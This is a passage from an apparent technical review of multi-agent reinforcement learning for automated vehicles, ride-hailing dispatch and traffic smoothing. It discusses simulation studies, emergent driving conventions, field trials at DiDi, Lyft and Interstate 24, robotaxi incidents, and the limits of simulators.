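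Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the baseline b, which is meant to isolate each car's contribution. But b does not depend on the car's own action, so it leaves the actor's update unchanged, as do the repaired baselines in Hoppe and colleagues' taxi study. Training b might still help indirectly if it shares layers with the critic, but no ablation removed only b.

### CoopDistill: a planner, corrections and a safety check

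*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a planner and lets the cars learn corrections to it. The connected automated vehicles share information about their motion and planned paths. The planner uses a potential game. When one player alone changes its action in such a game, a single function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Any joint action with the highest potential is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

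The crossing game is also a potential game. If the potential is 0 when both cars wait, it is 5 when either car goes alone and −92 when both go. The potential is therefore highest when exactly one car goes, but maximizing it doesn't determine which car that should be.

CoopDistill's planner estimates when each car will arrive and gives the one that should arrive first more incentive to accelerate. These incentives stay fixed during each calculation, so a car's payoff depends only on its own acceleration, and the estimated arrival order in effect selects the equilibrium before the optimiser starts.

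Every half second, the system works as follows:

1. The planner proposes an acceleration for each automated vehicle along its present path.
2. A shared policy, trained with MAPPO and a team reward, proposes a change in acceleration, a change in arrival time at the point of conflict, and a small sideways shift of the path.
3. A program simulates both joint plans a short way ahead, including the likely responses of human drivers.
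4. The cars follow the learned plan if the program predicts no collision involving an automated vehicle, no other new collision and no impossible manoeuvre, and if traffic progresses at least as well as under the planner. Otherwise they follow the planner.

Steps 3 and 4 form a safety layer, a program that can overrule the learned policy. It checks the joint plan because a shift that is safe for one car may close the gap another was about to use.

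The sideways shift is meant to break standstills. In one simulated crossing with seven vehicles, the planner had each car yield to the cars in its way until none could move. Changing speeds could not help because the paths still overlapped. With CoopDistill, cars moved slightly aside and one got through, which left room for the others to move.

Fang and colleagues tested scenes with six to 12 vehicles, of which roughly 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were automated. Each road layout had 480 test cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every vehicle got through safely, followed by the average delay in seconds.

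| Method | Merging | Roundabout | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 100.0; 15.9 | 47.9; 33.1 | 60.0; 16.1 |
| Auction for the right of way | 100.0; 15.9 | 66.9; 30.2 | 78.5; 13.6 |
| Bargaining planner | 90.2; 16.8 | 98.3; 22.0 | 77.1; 13.0 |
| Potential-game planner alone | 86.9; 13.7 | 71.7; 30.0 | 86.9; 11.5 |
| MAPPO | 100.0; 12.9 | 97.1; 23.5 | 78.5; 11.8 |
| Multi-agent deep Q-network | 96.0; 12.5 | 98.1; 20.0 | 74.8; 14.0 |
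| CoopDistill | 100.0; 10.3 | 98.8; 21.8 | 89.0; 10.6 |

Neither CoopDistill nor the four methods without learning had any collisions involving automated vehicles. MAPPO had such collisions in 0.8% of cases at the crossing, and the Q-network had them in 0.2% to 1.0% of cases across the three layouts. All methods had the same limits on braking and steering, so those limits alone did not prevent collisions. At the crossing, most of CoopDistill's success came from its planner, which had an 86.9% success rate on its own. Learning made a much larger difference at the roundabout, but the bargaining planner did almost as well as CoopDistill there.

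In the ablations, the full method succeeded in 94.4% of cases, averaged over the three layouts, compared with 80.7% for the planner alone. Replacing the learned corrections with complete instructions for acceleration and path lowered success to 88.9%, which suggests that improving an existing plan is easier than learning a whole one. CoopDistill also trains more often on scenes that the planner handles badly, but removing this feature lowered success by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

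Every learned version in the ablations kept the planner and the safety layer, and none had a collision involving an automated vehicle. The experiments therefore don't show how safe the learned policy would be on its own, or whether another rule for who goes first would work better. In a separate check, the cars followed the learned plan in 69.2% of decisions and fell back on the planner in the rest. Uncertain human responses and communication delays, which Fang and colleagues leave to future work, could make the safety layer's predictions less reliable.

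### Self-play and GIGAFLOW

In self-play, an extreme case of parameter sharing, copies of one policy drive all the cars, so nobody has to write rules for the surrounding traffic. The other drivers start out near-random and improve along with the policy, so training gradually becomes more demanding.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy at very large scale in Apple's simulator GIGAFLOW, without recordings of human drivers. This single PPO policy, with six million parameters, controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

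Training with identical drivers would give the policy little practice with unfamiliar ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore gave each agent random weights for collisions, red lights, comfort and other parts of the reward. Each agent could observe its own weights but not those of the others. Some drove cautiously, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. A policy that relies on every other car giving way does badly among these drivers. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play study, points out that the variety was still limited, since all of GIGAFLOW's agents used the same model of vehicle motion and received their goals in the same way.

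Skills such as merging in turn at a bottleneck emerged without human examples but needed a lot of training. In a test where an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one, cars from the left lane still merged unreliably after 10 billion training steps, but every car got through after 100 billion.

The trained policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In one, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. A simple rule controlled the other cars in that test, which followed the recorded paths of human drivers, so it only partly tested the policy with human behaviour.

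In the study, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents when it drove every vehicle and its reward weights put safety first. This result shows that copies of the policy coordinate very well with one another, but not how they would fare with human drivers or another company's cars.

*DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play and training a single car in ordinary simulated traffic produced similar average scores, with no consistent advantage for self-play.

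### Private conventions in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained self-play policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. In each encounter, the cars would have collided if both had kept their speed.

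The cars had a reliable way of deciding who went first in the crossing game, but it did not follow the traffic code. There were no collisions, yet in 59% of encounters the car on the main road let the other go first. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 cases.

They treated pedestrians in a similar way. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the car stopped in 14% of tests, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. Passing behind may avoid a collision, but a person on a crossing doesn't expect it.

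The reward did not penalise failing to give way, so it did not directly train the policy to follow the rule. The two Tartu policies also drove worse than GIGAFLOW's, scoring 29 and 30 out of 100 on one set of routes in the simulator CARLA, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The private convention might therefore disappear with a different reward or more training. Still, the experiment shows that an absence of collisions between copies is not evidence that they follow the rules of the road.

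The Tartu policies failed in other ways when they met cars controlled by a different program. In some CARLA tests, the policy's car pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road. In Waymax, 11% of the 56 failures that Sisask and colleagues examined happened because the policy's car moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. In self-play, the other car has learned to make room, and Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

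### Thirty minutes of human driving

If several conventions work equally well among copies, some information about people has to decide between them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a small "anchor" policy to imitate recorded drivers. They then train a second policy in self-play and add a penalty for departing from the anchor:

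loss = PPO loss + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor waits at a crossing with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0 if the learned policy's probability of waiting is also 0.9, about 0.37 if it is 0.5, and 1.76 if it is 0.1.

The two good outcomes of the crossing game have the same total reward, so even a small penalty can shift the policy towards the human convention. This may be why so little data is enough, but Cornelisse and colleagues write that the mechanism is not yet fully understood.

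Apart from the penalty, the reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows results from 10,000 nine-second scenarios that were not used in training. SMART is a method that learns mainly by imitation.

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
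| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions with replayed humans by two thirds, and more data barely helped. The remaining collisions were also less severe. In a comparison of two policies, 23.3% of collisions under self-play alone happened at more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% with an anchor. The anchored cars kept larger gaps and gave way more often, but they were slower than the cars trained by self-play alone, taking 64 steps to finish a scenario instead of 38. They also left the road more often in scenarios with replayed humans (1.4% compared with 0.6%).

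Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against the replayed human drivers. These policies had fewer at-fault collisions with the replayed drivers (0.2% to 0.3%) but more collisions with copies of themselves (0.8% to 1.2%), so training with one kind of partner did not fully prepare them for the other.

A recorded driver cannot slow down, hesitate or speed up in response to the car under test. These experiments therefore test whether a policy can keep out of people's way, but not whether it can negotiate with them over who goes first. Even on this easier test, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 most difficult scenarios. Better tests are hard to arrange because popular simulators typically model other drivers with simple rules or recordings (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed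 Automated and Human Traffic*).

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) had already used an anchor, with 200 scenarios and 140 million training steps, compared with 20 billion steps in the newer study. *SPACeR* (2025) takes its human-like reward signal from a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation ties a policy to the recorded drivers when self-play might find something better. That concern is reasonable for skills such as avoiding a skid, but a better convention for deciding who goes first is of little use if the other driver doesn't follow it.

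### Models trained on different road rules

Hammond and colleagues tested directly conflicting conventions, using language models instead of reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 to make way for an emergency vehicle, one following the American rule of moving to the right and the other an Indian rule of moving to the left. GPT-4 Vision described the traffic scene to both, and each then chose an action.

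The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with two of 40 (5%) for two models without the special training. Each specialised model had learned a workable rule, but if one car pulls right and the other left, they may block both sides of the road for an ambulance.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but fine-tuning might have made the models worse at the task in some other way. Pairing two models trained on the same country's rule would show how much of the failure came from the clash between rules. The models are also old, and the test provides little evidence about policies that learn to drive by trial and error.

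Newer models can still disagree in this way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests models that must coordinate without practising together. In one of its games, a light can stand for a cat or a dog, and either meaning works if both players use it. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice was arbitrary, picked a meaning and called it "natural". GPT 5.2, playing the other role, independently called the opposite meaning natural. One episode doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a capable model can mistake its own habit for the obvious choice.

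Coordination with people can also fail. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested five language models in place of a human player in encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The models did not coordinate effectively, and methods that had worked in games without movement did not fix the problem. The other player's movements were recorded, so this test also did not include people responding to the models.

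Cars from different makers could avoid such clashes by following a common rule, as human drivers do with the traffic code. Developers using reinforcement learning would need to put the rule into the reward or the safety layer, because self-play may settle on a different one. Companies could also test their policies against one another's before using them on the road, which would reveal clashes that can't appear when a policy is tested only against copies of itself.

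### Long lines of identical cars

Even when cars agree on who goes first, a small slowdown can grow as it passes down a long line of cars that all respond in the same way. Suppose the first of 25 cars briefly slows by 2 kilometres an hour. If each following car slows by 5% more than the one ahead, the last car slows by 2 × 1.05²⁴, or about 6.5 kilometres an hour. If each slows by 5% less, the last car slows by only about 0.6 kilometres an hour.

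In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 25 human drivers following one another in Hefei, China, and found that small changes in speed died out along the line. When they simulated a line of cars with a commercial type of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, the same kind of small changes grew into six waves of slow traffic. Across their simulated scenarios, fuel use was 2.7 to 5.0 times as high when small changes grew in this way.

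Their proposed explanation is how people choose their gaps. Cruise control typically keeps a distance of about s₀ + vT, where s₀ is the gap when stationary, v is the speed and T is a fixed time. Human drivers vary T, and above a certain speed their largest gaps grow much faster than this formula predicts. The extra space lets a driver absorb a small slowdown by easing off instead of braking, so the driver behind has less to react to.

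The comparison is between real people and simulated simple cruise control, and does not include learned policies. It also cannot separate the effects of two differences, because the cruise controls were identical to one another and followed a more rigid rule than people do. Being identical does not by itself make cars unstable. In the example with 25 cars, all the followers respond in the same way in both cases, and the disturbance dies out when each brakes a little less than the car ahead.

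When a fleet shares one policy, a slight overreaction can repeat in every car, with no different driver in between to dampen it. Adding random variation might help, but varied cars can still overreact on average. An operator could instead reward the policy for smoothing out changes in speed and test it in long lines of cars that all use it. Tests with two cars at a crossing or a dozen at a roundabout are too small to reveal this failure.

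## Trials on real streets and platforms, and the limits of simulators

Almost all the fleet results so far come from simulation. The table lists four cases in which learned policies have directed real vehicles, all driven by humans.

| System | Status | What learned |
|---|---|---|
| DiDi dispatch | In service from 2017 | Values learned from past trips |
| DiDi repositioning | Trials with 61 and about 1,200 drivers | One network for all drivers, trained beforehand |
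| Lyft matching | In service since 2021 | One set of values for all drivers, updated live |
| Interstate 24 traffic smoothing | Five-day trial with 100 cars | Controllers trained as single agents, then copied |

None of these fleets had separate policies learning at the same time on the road. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) brought multi-agent learning to a real road, but its agents set speed limits rather than controlling vehicles.

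### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The Interstate 24 test, held near Nashville, Tennessee, in the week of 14 November 2022, was meant to dampen stop-and-go waves like those in the simulated line of cars with cruise control. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), more than 150 trained drivers took part during five morning rush hours. They followed two fixed routes around a stretch of motorway with almost 300 cameras.

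*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two layers in detail. A central planner estimated traffic conditions and sent each car a target speed. A controller in each car then adjusted the car's speed to that target and to the vehicle ahead. The planner's external traffic data were about three minutes old, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels three kilometres in that time. The planner therefore combined these data with speed reports that the test cars sent every second.

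Some of the cars' controllers used deep reinforcement learning, while others used conventional control methods. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes the learned controllers as single-agent algorithms scaled up to 100 vehicles. The test therefore shows that copies of a learned controller can run in real traffic, but not that cars can learn to coordinate there.

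*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post from the University of California, Berkeley, puts the energy savings around the controlled cars at 15% to 20%. This is weak evidence for the learned controllers because the fleet mixed several kinds of controller, and the team could change them overnight after seeing the previous day's data. Five mornings are also too few to measure well how much traffic varies from day to day.

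### DiDi's advice to idle drivers

DiDi tested learned repositioning around 2020 with an app that directed idle drivers to their next location. The first trial ran for two weeks with 61 experienced drivers in three cities. DiDi randomly assigned drivers either to receive advice or to choose for themselves where to go. It paid the advised drivers a bonus for each task they completed.

Across all the drivers, hourly income was up to 2.6% higher with the advice. Among drivers who had no priority in receiving orders, it was 6.1% and 13.1% higher in two of the cities and rose less in the third. But the trial had only 61 drivers in three cities, or about ten per group in each city and fewer without priority, so one driver's good fortnight could change these figures a lot.

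DiDi also found that drivers who followed the advice closely earned 9% more than those who did not. Random assignment does not make this a fair comparison, because drivers chose how closely to follow the advice, and conscientious drivers might earn more with or without it.

The second trial had about 1,200 drivers in three other cities. All the drivers used the same network, so the program could have sent drivers in similar situations to the same destination, a problem called action homogenisation. To avoid this, it chose destinations at random, giving better ones a higher probability. In a simulation with 1,600 vehicles, this method raised hourly income by about 10% compared with always choosing the best destination.

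In two of the cities, advised drivers earned 3.1% and 6.8% more per hour than comparable drivers without advice. To check whether this could be chance, DiDi drew 5,000 random comparison groups from a larger pool. The advised drivers' income fell outside the range that contained 95% of those groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the advised drivers were volunteers with bonuses for following instructions, so differences in motivation could still explain the higher earnings.

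### Why a test on half the drivers can mislead

In those two cities, the advised drivers made up only about 1% of all vehicles. They may have earned more by taking passengers from the other 99%.

Suppose 100 drivers compete for 60 requests an hour. A new policy sends some of them early to places where requests will appear, so each of these drivers gets twice as many trips as a driver without the policy. The policy does not bring in extra passengers.

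| Drivers with the new policy | Hourly trips per driver with it | Hourly trips per driver without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.60 | – |

A standard A/B test gives the new policy to a random half of the drivers and compares the two halves. Here the policy would appear to double the number of trips, although giving it to everyone would change nothing. Testing the policy on one driver barely affects the others, but it only measures whether that driver gains, not what would happen if every driver used the policy.

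The bias can also go the other way. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains that a better matching algorithm at Lyft would spread drivers more evenly across a city. That would also help riders and drivers in the comparison group, so the difference between the groups would understate the full effect.

### Lyft's test by time period

Lyft runs central matching every few seconds. The value of each possible trip is its advantage, based on a learned V(s), here a driver's expected future earnings at a given place and time. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, it is

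fare + V(destination) − V(present location)

For example, a driver at a place worth $225 might have a choice of two trips, each with a $20 fare. The trip to an airport that is short of drivers and worth $235 has a value of 20 + 235 − 225 = $30, while the trip to a quiet suburb worth $205 has a value of 20 + 205 − 225 = $0.

Lyft updates V continuously from all drivers' results. When drivers became scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, the values rose, then returned to normal within days. Lyft uses a weighted sum of factors such as area and time of day because it considered deep networks too opaque for such a critical system.

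DiDi started using learned dispatch earlier, in 2017, according to *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Ride-Hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* describes a platform that matches tens of millions of requests a day. Azagirre and colleagues explain that earlier systems of this kind learned from historical data, then kept their values fixed for a period such as a week.

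Lyft evaluated its algorithm in 2021 with a switchback test, which turns a new algorithm on and off for everyone in a region at the same time. A simplified version randomly assigns the old or new algorithm to the first hour and the other to the second, then repeats this for each later pair of hours. The second week reverses the schedule, so each hour of the week is tested once with each algorithm.

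One-hour periods can be too short, because drivers take time to spread out. Suppose the new algorithm gradually raises the share of requests served from 80% to 86% over three hours, and the share falls at the same pace when the algorithm is off. If the algorithms alternate every hour, the share rises from 80% to 82% in one hour and falls to 80% in the next. Both hours average 81%, so the test shows no effect. With six-hour periods, the operator can discard the first three hours of each and measure the full six-point difference.

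At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle, so the test needed periods of more than four hours. Longer periods leave fewer to compare, since a week has 168 one-hour periods but only 28 six-hour ones. Lyft ran the test for a month in all its cities.

With the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and adopted the algorithm everywhere in late 2021.

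The test's design and scale make this the strongest field evidence among the four cases, but Azagirre and colleagues give no error ranges for these figures. A switchback test also misses slow changes, such as drivers joining or leaving the platform. Some of the extra riders may have come from competitors. The old algorithm already used central matching, so the test measures the benefit of adding learned values to that matching.

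Lyft also has an algorithm that redistributes bikes and scooters, though Azagirre and colleagues do not describe it as learned. All the results in earlier sections for learned bike rebalancing come from simulation.

### Robotaxis that stop together

Several news reports describe robotaxis, automated vehicles that carry paying passengers, blocking one another or stopping together. In San Francisco, 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van on Brannan Street. The van had apparently parked in the lane, and the cars would not cross a double solid line to pass it (Herger, 2026, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*).

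*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane, leaving a Tesla stuck between two Waymos. The reported cause is one car's wrong turn rather than two conflicting conventions, although the incident resembles the clash between fleets A and B at the crossing.

During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, Waymos ran out of charge while idling and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In another incident, two Waymos stood at a junction for 50 minutes until a woman behind them called the police (*‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*).

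The causes given in these reports are a road marking, a wrong turn and empty batteries, none of which involves cars learning together. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the glitches to new situations for which the cars have no scripted response. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, links a November recall to closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

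Cars with the same software can get stuck together even if they don't learn. If 23 drivers decided independently whether to wait behind the van, and each had a 90% chance of waiting, all 23 would wait only about 9% of the time. But if the cars share a fixed rule against crossing the line, they all wait every time. Individual news stories don't show how often this happens, but an operator can check for it by testing many copies of the software at the same obstacle.

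### What simulators leave out

A simulator would need to model parked vans and limited batteries to reproduce these incidents. The simulators used for dispatch and rebalancing also simplify more ordinary conditions, including demand.

Many simulators replay recorded trips, so the same people request the same trips whatever the fleet does. On a real platform, shorter waits might attract more riders, and people in a neglected district might stop opening the app. A replay leaves out both effects, so it can underestimate the value of good service.

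Trip records also omit people who wanted a vehicle and did not get one. Suppose 20 people rent bikes at a station between 7:30 and 8:00, the station then runs out, and no bikes arrive until 9:00. The records show 20 rentals between 7:30 and 9:00, but if demand continued at the same rate, 60 people wanted a bike. In a simulator that replays the records, a truck that brings bikes at 8:00 gets no reward, although it could have made 40 more rentals possible. Researchers can estimate the missing demand from periods when bikes were available, but they have to assume that demand was similar when the station was empty.

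Simulated drivers also tend to be more obedient than real ones. DiDi's method assumed that drivers always followed its suggestions, but drivers in its trials could refuse, and DiDi had to pay them to take part. Other road users may adapt too, and on the two-route network this changed which algorithms did best.

Inaccurate travel times are another weakness of simulators. A seven-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at 35 kilometres an hour and 21 minutes at 20. A simulator that uses the higher speed during a traffic jam will show many more available cars than the operator would really have.

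Adding random noise during training can make a policy less dependent on exact conditions. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* cites an experiment on a scaled-down road system in which travel time at a roundabout was 5% lower with a policy trained with noise in its observations and actions than with one trained without noise. However, such noise does not make up for the missing bike customers.

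### RideGym and the effect of exploration noise

Published results are also hard to compare because researchers use different simulators. The survey *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (2023) lists several open simulators, but researchers often build their own. *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, July 2026) introduced a shared simulator for ride-sharing dispatch, in which researchers can replace the dispatch method while keeping the same streets, requests, cars and reward.

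Zhao and colleagues tested five learning methods and several simple rules with 1,000 cars in Manhattan. The learning methods scored each possible pairing of a car with an order, and a central system used the scores to match them. The cars could carry four passengers and combine trips.

They found that the results depended heavily on how the methods explored during training. Cars cannot explore independently here, because two cars can't take the same order. Programs therefore add noise to the scores before matching, and RideGym compares two ways of doing this:

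- Infinite noise sets the score of each pair to infinity with probability ε, which forces the matching program to choose that pair if it can.
- Scaled noise adds a random number to each score, with a standard deviation of ε times the standard deviation of all the scores.

In both cases, ε falls from 1 to 0 during training. The next table shows the percentage of orders assigned to a car in tests after training, averaged over three runs. The nearest-car rule does not learn, so it has only one result for each hour.

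| Method | 10–11 a.m., infinite noise | 10–11 a.m., scaled noise | 6–7 p.m., infinite noise | 6–7 p.m., scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-car rule | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| REDA | 91.0 | 96.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| BMG-Q | 94.4 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| MF-DDQN | 83.6 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Assignment-Net | 75.4 | 95.8 | 73.7 | 87.2 |
| CV-Net | 87.9 | 96.2 | 75.1 | 79.4 |

In the evening peak, every learning method served fewer orders than the nearest-car rule under infinite noise, but more under scaled noise. BMG-Q fell from first to last among the five learning methods, while the bottom two, Assignment-Net and MF-DDQN, became the best. Two studies that each tested only one kind of noise could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about which method was better.

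Infinite noise may cause too much exploration even when ε is small. If an order has 50 possible cars and ε is 5%, the chance that at least one of its pairs has an infinite score is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so noise could determine most assignments. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the noise may force several cars towards the same order, and the matching program has to discard all but one of these choices.

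Waiting time matters as well as the share of orders served. With infinite noise, the learning methods served fewer orders than the nearest-car rule at the peak, but their average wait was 1.3 to 1.5 minutes instead of 2.2. The reward also partly explains why they served fewer orders. It gives one point per order plus a little for distance, and subtracts 0.04 points for every minute until drop-off. An order that takes much more than 25 minutes can lower the reward, so the learning methods can turn it down.

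Central matching did not guarantee a good result either. A rule that minimised total pickup distance served 74.1% of orders at the peak, fewer than a rule that sent the nearest car to each order in turn.

Other groups also need to check the new rankings. The test covers two hours of one day. Assignment-Net, which gained the most from scaled noise at the peak, comes from earlier work by Zhao and Li, who also helped devise that noise. RideGym does not yet support a single central learner such as their Triple-BERT, so researchers cannot use it to test whether central training is better.

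RideGym also makes many of the usual simplifications. It replays recorded trips, has no congestion and uses an average speed of 35 kilometres an hour in both the morning and the evening test. With scaled noise, Assignment-Net completed nearly nine trips per car in the peak hour, which would be hard to match in heavy traffic. Each order is randomly assigned one to four passengers, with equal probability. Two orders fit together in an empty car only 37.5% of the time, so sharing would be easier if most real customers travelled alone.

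A shared simulator makes results easier to reproduce, but every method tested on it faces the same unrealistic conditions. A platform could check the simulator by running its existing dispatch rule in it and comparing the waiting times with real ones. A harder test would be to use the simulator to predict the result of a switchback experiment before running the experiment.
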